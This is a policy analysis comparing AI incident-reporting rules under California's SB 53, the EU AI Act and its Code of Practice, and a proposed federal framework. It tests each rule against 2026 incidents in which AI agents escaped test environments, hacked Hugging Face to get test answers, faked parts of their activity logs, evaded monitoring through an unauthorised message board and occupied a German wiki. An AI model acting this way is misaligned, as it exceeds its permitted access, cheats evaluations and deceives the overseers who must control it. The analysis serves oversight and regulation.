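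The same page gives developers little guidance. It lists the two kinds of submission, repeats some of the Legislature's findings and refers readers to the bill. It does not explain when a loss of control begins, or how much a model's deception must raise the risk of catastrophe to be reportable. A developer with a borderline case has to settle these questions with its own lawyers, who may well advise that it does not have to report.

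The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. The study presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma: rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to help by producing evidence for later rules. By that standard, the high reporting threshold is a weakness, because developers supply little evidence about failures until somebody has been hurt.

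Singer and colleagues say that California will need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. They say that early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Singer and two of his co-authors also helped write the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify", so they have a stake in that approach. This makes their admission that the law needs strengthening more persuasive.

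GovAI recommends more specific additions, including mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 does not exclude internal use, since the report must state whether an incident was associated with it. But the law's harm requirement limits reporting of these incidents, because a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory will seldom injure anyone. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, whereas SB 53 requires Cal OES only to review the reports it receives.

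A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but its built-in procedure for updates is limited. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so the annual review could bring more companies under the law without expanding the kinds of events they must report.

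Some critics of regulation see the law's narrowness as a strength. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experimentation and lets lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Both arguments favour disclosure over technical mandates, but neither is a reason to keep the reporting threshold high, because lawmakers would struggle to base rules on demonstrated risks if developers could withhold most of the incidents that demonstrate them.

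OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived the kill switch he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang (2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include expanded incident reporting, state baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and deployment, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. These are still proposals, and Congress could supersede them, since SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an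 equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own.

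## The European rule: serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents by the harm that results, whatever the model did to cause it, and one death can be enough. The 200 hospital deaths in the earlier example would clearly be a serious incident under the Act, though SB 53 would probably not cover them.

The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. Article 73 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report them mainly to national authorities. Article 55 is the closer comparison with SB 53 and Cantwell's framework because it is the duty that mainly affects frontier developers.

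The two duties can overlap because the Act treats models and systems differently. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A recruitment firm might build a screening tool on another company's model and find that the tool has rejected every applicant with a foreign surname. Once both duties take effect, the firm might have to report this to a national authority under Article 73, and the model's developer might have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55.

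### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* limits this to risks specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the models.

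Few companies could confidently check a model against that definition, so the Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold is ten times as high, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under Article 55 but not SB 53.

The European threshold is also more flexible. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A small model that was unusually good at hacking could therefore come under the European rule, though not under SB 53.

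The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these risks assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, or to add criteria based on what models can do. A low threshold does little harm to incident reporting itself, since a company without serious incidents has none to report, but the AI Office would have to supervise many more companies, most of them far from the frontier.

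Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this exception matters less every month because frontier developers replace their models so often.

It is less clear whether Article 55 covers a model that its developer has never released. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can apply to a model used only inside a company if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for research might meet neither condition. If such a model caused an incident during testing and the company then abandoned it, the company could argue that the model never reached the European market, so Article 55 never applied.

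Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already dispute how far the Act reaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 delay

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. Annex III lists sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Annex I adds AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

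Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to that office instead.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete report first.

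Article 73 is more specific than SB 53 about what must happen after an incident is reported. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately, even if it decides to take no action. An American bill could usefully borrow the rule on altering the system. In the earlier example of an agent that trained an unauthorised copy of itself, such a rule would have required staff to notify an authority before deleting the copy.

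Some providers have a narrower reporting duty. Under Article 73, for example, a manufacturer of AI-based medical devices has to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, because EU medical device law has its own reporting rules.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act and delayed its high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amended *Article 113* moves the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It does not list Article 73, which is in a different chapter, among the postponed provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date.

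Article 73 seems to be formally in force, but it may not apply to any system yet, because the postponed provisions include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody has to report until then. A national authority might answer that the EU would have postponed Article 73 too if it had wanted that result. The provider has the better argument, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems needs a rule in force that identifies those systems, but no court appears to have settled the point. The delay does not affect Article 55.

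### The definition of a serious incident

Both duties rely on Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly ..." one of several harms (quoted in the law firm DLA Piper's 2025 guide to the reporting rules).

**Death or serious harm to health.** One victim is enough, and the definition does not restrict how the system caused the harm. The earlier case of a chatbot that encouraged a child to hurt herself could therefore qualify if she was badly injured, whereas SB 53 has no obvious category for it.

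**Disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption must be both "serious and irreversible". If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for nine hours, most residents would call the outage serious, but on a literal reading it would be reversible because engineers had restored the supply. The outage could still qualify under another heading, for instance if a patient at home died when her ventilator lost power.

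**Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.** This heading covers breaches of EU laws intended to protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. The definition doesn't require the breach to be serious, so unlawfully rejecting a single job applicant might qualify. The Commission has proposed a narrower reading in draft guidance on Article 73. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale would be reportable. The examples include credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and biometric identification that frequently misidentifies people of certain backgrounds.

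**Serious harm to property or the environment.** The Act sets no monetary threshold for this harm. In the earlier example, the shipping company lost $900 million worth of data, just short of SB 53's threshold. That loss would surely be serious under the AI Act. The developer's best argument would be that data is not "property", which the Act does not define.

The words "directly or indirectly" extend the definition to harm that occurs through another person's decision. If a model left an allergy out of a summary of a patient's records, and a doctor then prescribed a drug that killed the patient, the omission would have led to the death indirectly. Without these words, developers of general-purpose models would have relatively little to report, because most of the harm their models do outside the laboratory involves someone else's product or choices.

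It is hard to tell where indirect causation stops. A fraudster might use a model to correct the spelling in one of 400 emails sent to a victim, who then loses her house. The model contributed slightly to the harm, but hardly enough to make the fraud an AI incident. SB 53 requires a "material" contribution to the harm, but the European definition has no equivalent word.

The harm must actually have happened, however broad the causation test. If a pharmacist had noticed the allergy and refused to dispense the drug, the same error would have been a near miss, and neither Article 55 nor Article 73 would have required a report. The AI Act covers far more kinds of harm than SB 53 but has the same main weakness as an early warning system. It also lacks California's exception for a model that deceives its own developer.

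Another complication is that the definition refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 regulates *models*. A developer might argue that a model under test, with no product around it, was not yet a system. This argument would seldom succeed for agents. The European Commission says they typically count as AI systems because they usually have some form of interface.

The Commission's draft guidance could have answered some of these questions, but it came late and its scope is limited. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) gives 7 November as the deadline for comments. In spring 2026, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported that guidance on serious incidents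 was still on the AI Office's list of documents due that year.

The European Commission's draft (2025) acknowledges that the Act does not define "incident", and it does not cover reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk. Frontier developers can consult it on the shared definition, but they cannot safely rely on it. The AI Office could decide, for example, that an infringement of fundamental rights need not be large-scale to be reportable under Article 55. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) notes that the law is still not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

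### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

*Article 55* requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but it does not give a deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more precise deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

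Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers incidents. Its deadlines for a first report depend on what the model's involvement led to and largely match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems.

| What happened | Article 55, for companies following the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
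| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

The Code allows companies to miss these deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

Under Article 73, the final deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the incident, while under the Code it runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The Code's rule suits general-purpose models, because their developers may hear of an accident long before they have any reason to connect it with their model. But it may also give more time to a developer that makes little effort to find out whether its model was involved.

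The Code partly deals with that problem by requiring a company to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, without waiting for proof. The wording leaves some doubt about when the reporting period starts, because suspecting that a model was involved is not quite the same as being aware of it. A cautious company would count from the day its suspicion became reasonable.

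The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is the most relevant to frontier developers and the hardest to reconcile with the Act. It covers cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, in which an intruder or the model itself accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage. Unlike SB 53, the Code appears to require developers to report such a theft even if nobody is hurt.

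But Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A company whose model weights had been stolen could argue that it had no serious incident to report until the theft led to one of the listed harms. On that view, the five-day deadline would shorten the usual 15 days when a cyberattack also caused serious damage to property.

The AI Office could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to the developer's property, since the weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce. If an attack exposed personal data, the office could point to the EU's data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. It could also cite the Code's instruction that signatories interpret its commitments in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. These are good arguments, and most companies would be wise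 to report. But a company that did not want to report a harmless breach would have a credible legal case. An American bill could easily prevent the same dispute by listing serious cybersecurity breaches in its definition.

### What a report must contain

The first report under Commitment 9 must cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
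- the material available on the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do in response;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The company may leave gaps, but it must record what it does not yet know. Even so, the list requires much more than SB 53 does.

Later reports must add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They must also describe any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model. The company carries out this investigation itself, and Commitment 9 does not require an outside one.

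The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, a developer that learned on 1 March that its model had carried out a serious cyberattack would have until 6 March to file its first report. If it filed on that day, updates would be due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolved the incident on 10 May, its final report would be due by 9 July.

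Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company makes that judgment first, and the Code does not require proof that the measures work. A company could therefore stop the monthly updates by declaring an incident resolved too early, or put off the final report by leaving the incident open. If it left the incident open, though, the AI Office would keep receiving updates and could ask why the repair was taking so long.

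Signatories also have to look for incidents. The Code tells them to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. Signatories must keep the relevant records for at least five years. The Code explains that evidence of what led to an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company realises a serious incident has occurred, so companies need to collect it beforehand.

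The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies include data on near misses only when they report a serious incident to which the near misses are probably connected. For example, a developer whose agents had escaped from a test network a dozen times without doing harm would have nothing to file under Commitment 9. If another escape then did serious damage, the developer would have to mention the earlier ones in its report.

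To encourage candour, the Code says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a company's notification does not automatically lead to sanctions. It adds that whether the principle will hold in practice remains to be seen. That doubt is reasonable, because the Code doesn't promise that the AI Office will ignore a violation of the Act that a report reveals. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the reports, and Commitment 9 does not require anyone to publish them.

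The Commission has also published a form for Article 55 reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates it to 4 November 2025 and says that its fields follow Commitment 9. According to act legal, one would expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

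### Who has signed, and what binds the others

Most of the leading Western developers have accepted these commitments. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Many smaller signatories are unlikely to need that chapter, since it applies only to models with systemic risk.

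Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI, Euronews reported (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and the Commission's list of signatories still does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

Article 55 binds these companies anyway if they provide a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They must show compliance by "alternative adequate means" and still report serious incidents without undue delay. Releasing a model openly does not exempt them either. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, open-source models lose their partial exemption from the Act's general duties if they carry systemic risk.

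Non-signatories have no fixed deadline. If Meta took 12 days to report a serious cyberattack by one of its models, it could argue that it had needed the time to confirm the model's role. The AI Office would probably point out that Meta's competitors had accepted a limit of five days, but it would still have to show that the delay was "undue". A signatory that took 12 days would be in a weaker position. Because the Code is voluntary, missing its deadline would not itself break the law, but it would be strong evidence that the signatory had violated Article 55.

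### The AI Office's powers and fines

The Commission could not punish violations of Article 55 during the article's first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which provides for fines on their developers. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw or recall it. SB 53 gives Cal OES none of these powers. Access to the model may be the most useful of them after an incident, because it lets the AI Office test the developer's explanation itself.

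Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's global annual turnover. RiskTemplate gives €15 million as the alternative maximum. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A fine that size could matter even to a very large company, but the AI Office has yet to show how readily it would impose one for a late or missing report.

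Article 73 has a similar maximum fine. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts it at €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office prefers to begin by talking with a company's staff about its practices, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It says it may use its formal powers when these talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office has also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These might alert it to incidents that developers have not reported.

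The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to MLex (2026), which also reported that legal experts worried the EU had limited means to punish AI companies. One of these experts, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, said the Act was "not enough to regulate frontier AI models", particularly on cybersecurity. His criticism fits the incident rules fairly well, since the only explicit reference to cybersecurity breaches is in a voluntary code.

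Staffing may be as much of a constraint as the law, because the AI Office needs people to check the detailed root cause analyses it receives. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter praised the office's technical staff but said it needed many more of them. They supported increasing its AI safety unit to 100 people and wanted it to pay technical staff considerably more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

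Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on what it called the first test of these powers. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to Constantin's account of that report. Officials said in Foo (2026) that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. At the time, the Commission could not yet have fined them for not reporting the incidents.

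## Incidents of 2026 tested against the three rules

OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. Officials in California, where the company is based, concluded that state law had not required a report. Cantwell's framework would very probably cover the attack, though this won't be certain until there is a bill. It is harder to tell whether the three rules cover other incidents of 2026, mostly because those incidents did little measurable damage.

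### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and on a more powerful, unreleased model. They left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local's summary of an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

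Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried it out.

OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI staff gave about the events at a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. The company's monitoring had not flagged the agents' behaviour, and staff noticed it about two months late because of an unrelated outage. They found that the agents were sharing results on an unauthorised message board and shut the board down. The agents set it up again within two days, and the attack followed. Mission Local reports that OpenAI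 acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

These dates would have mattered if California had required a report, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 21 July, the deadline would have been 5 August, the day its staff described the attack on stage. It would have been earlier if OpenAI discovered the incident when staff found the message board.

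At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, gave the state's official interpretation that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already checked the attack against SB 53's four categories. Three of them require actual harm, but the attack had killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

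Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet parts of the remaining category, deception, but doubted that it met all of them. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

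The case for reporting became stronger after Snow spoke, when METR published its finding later in August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception of the developer, and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. But a model can be good at hacking, and dishonest about it, without materially increasing the risk of a billion-dollar disaster. The state's reading is still defensible, although it is weaker than it was on 10 August.

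Even with a report, California might not have learned much. Arnold and Llerena say a minimal report could omit details such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before. They add that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, so those states would face the same difficulty.

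Cantwell clearly had this attack in mind. She called it "an unprecedented security incident" at the July hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, and her framework lists agents that escape from secure testing environments among the dangers. If a bill made such escapes reportable, this one would have required a report even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. The attack would not be covered if the bill were limited to the framework's one quoted example, unsafe recursive self-improvement, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to build a better model.

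### Reactions in California

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The state would still have had to show the increased risk, but not an injury.

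A spokesperson for Newsom rejected the criticism, telling Mission Local that its questions ignored the governor's decision to sign SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that regulation belonged at the federal level.

None of the escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The main proposal for changing this is the expanded incident reporting that Newsom's office recommended on 18 November. Part of the expansion could be restoring broader categories of critical safety incident. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments made before SB 53 passed limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million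 to $1 million.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires the state to prove that OpenAI had a critical safety incident to report. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and other material that was mostly public already. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

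### The German wiki and other incidents

In May, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Next Web reports that the agents occupied the site for two months and used it to communicate with one another. Outside researchers found the messages. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI, whose leadership had known for weeks, confirmed it the next day.

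The takeover caused no measurable harm, and Mission Local concluded that SB 53 did not cover it. The 18,000 unwanted messages must have annoyed anyone who still used the wiki, but they would hardly amount to serious harm to property under the AI Act. Under Cantwell's wording, the agents had escaped their developer's direction for two months, and most people would call that a serious lapse in control.

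News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU about the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not reported it. The confusion may come from Regnier's wording. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he says only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could have been the one about Hugging Face.

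The record is clearer for RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. In September, independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the episode but had not received a formal incident report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That inference is fair, though by OpenAI's account there was no harm to report.

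Some of Anthropic's 20 incomplete visa applications, described earlier, reached the State Department in May and the rest in August, which suggests that Anthropic had either not noticed the first ones or not fixed the cause. Neither California nor the EU would have required the company to report them, because they did not injure anyone, damage property or disrupt critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether they amount to a "serious failure", since the damage was trivial but a model under test had acted on a live government system.

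After OpenAI's July disclosure, other companies looked for similar events of their own. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its runs, according to a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Mission Local reports that models at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. In September, Google made a disclosure about the systems of three companies. The number of companies matters little under SB 53, because three intrusions that injured nobody, did less than $1 billion in damage and involved no deception of the developer would be no more reportable than one.

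### Near misses

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a good argument for reporting near misses. OpenAI's staff found a large group of agents coordinating without permission and shut down the message board. At that point, nobody outside the company was known to have been harmed through Hugging Face. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone. If it had told a regulator, someone might have asked whether shutting down the board was enough.

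Such episodes seem to be common. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and the two sides may define loss of control differently, but it is far larger than the number of incidents known to the public. If none of them hurt anyone, all of them could have gone unreported to Cal OES.

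The AI Act would not do much better. Its definition of a serious incident requires harm, and under the Code of Practice companies report near misses only as background to a serious incident. If the AI Office accepted the attack on Hugging Face as a serious incident, OpenAI would have to describe the message board in its report, because the two were closely connected. By then the information would be useful mainly for explaining the attack.

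Cantwell's framework may or may not cover an escape that does no damage. Her list of dangers includes escapes whether or not they cause damage, but the word "serious" would let a developer argue that a brief escape was trivial. In an incident from July, another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI disclosed the escape the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, and KQED reports that the company paused the model. A post on GitHub may do no harm, but a regulator would probably want to know that the model had crossed a boundary the company had set.

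A rule on escapes would also need an exception for tests in which researchers ask a model to escape. KQED describes one from April, in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed system and get a message out. The model succeeded, and then got onto the wider internet on its own initiative. A regulator would learn little from a report of the requested escape beyond what the model could do. A bill could exempt whatever the testers had asked for and require a report of anything the model did beyond that.

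### Models in testing

In most of these incidents the models were not serving customers. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were more capable than anything available to the public and ran with fewer restrictions. They expect the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow. A reporting rule that starts at release would therefore not cover the period when a model may be most dangerous.

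SB 53 handles this fairly well, because it covers a frontier model whether or not the developer releases it. If one of OpenAI's unreleased agents had injured somebody, the fact that the model was unreleased would not have exempted the company from reporting.

In Europe, whether the AI Act applies may depend on whether the model has been released. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters argues that this exemption probably covers the Hugging Face attack, since the test was internal and the affected model unreleased. If so, OpenAI was not required to file the report it submitted. Bastians and Herbosch, however, conclude that the attack was reportable.

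The strongest argument for a duty to report is that one of the two models was already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe and that its provider must report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, as it has said publicly, but the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system indirectly leads to, so a supporting role might be enough. An attack by an unreleased model working alone would be much harder to bring under the Act.

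The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex. A test that was meant to stay in a sealed environment but reached another company's servers is arguably both exempt testing and real-world testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. His reading fits the exemption's purpose, which is to let laboratories experiment freely on their own premises.

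The Commission told MLex that internal use, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was not enough for legal certainty. He wants the Commission to clarify the exemption and thinks the Act will need updating if the broad reading is right. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reports that in October the Commission demanded information from both companies about their incidents, so it evidently does not consider the matter outside its authority.

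Of the three, Cantwell's framework most clearly covers unreleased models. An agent can escape from a secure testing environment only while somebody is testing it, so a bill that covered such escapes would have to cover models before their release. The drafters would still need to avoid wording that excluded these models, such as a definition of "covered model" that applied only after release.

### Injury and other kinds of damage

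SB 53 gives far more weight to a minor injury than to heavy financial damage. That weighting suits a law about mass casualties better than it suits the incidents of 2026, nearly all of which involved computers.

Governments usually take computer intrusions seriously even when no one is injured. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", which would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. California law requires companies to disclose some data breaches. If the agents had taken customers' personal data, Hugging Face, the victim, might have had to notify people, while the company whose agents took the data would have had nothing to report under SB 53.

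An invented case shows how much the kind of damage matters. Suppose an American developer with revenue of $3 billion has trained a model using 4 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in June. On 2 March, during an internal test, the model leaves its test network and deletes the stock records of a logistics company in Rotterdam. Rebuilding the records costs $120 million, frozen food worth $50 million spoils because nobody can find it in time, and the company loses $30 million in orders. The losses total $200 million, and nobody is hurt. The developer learns on 9 March that its model was responsible and abandons the release.

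**Under SB 53,** the model is above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the developer counts as large because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer must therefore report this incident if it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

Nobody gained access to the model's weights. The developer lost control of the model, but nobody died or was injured as a result. Even if the lost orders count as property, $200 million is a fifth of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the harm came from a risk that might have grown past $1 billion, but the text does not easily support that reading. The only remaining ground for a report is deception, so the developer has nothing to report if the model did not try to hide what it was doing.

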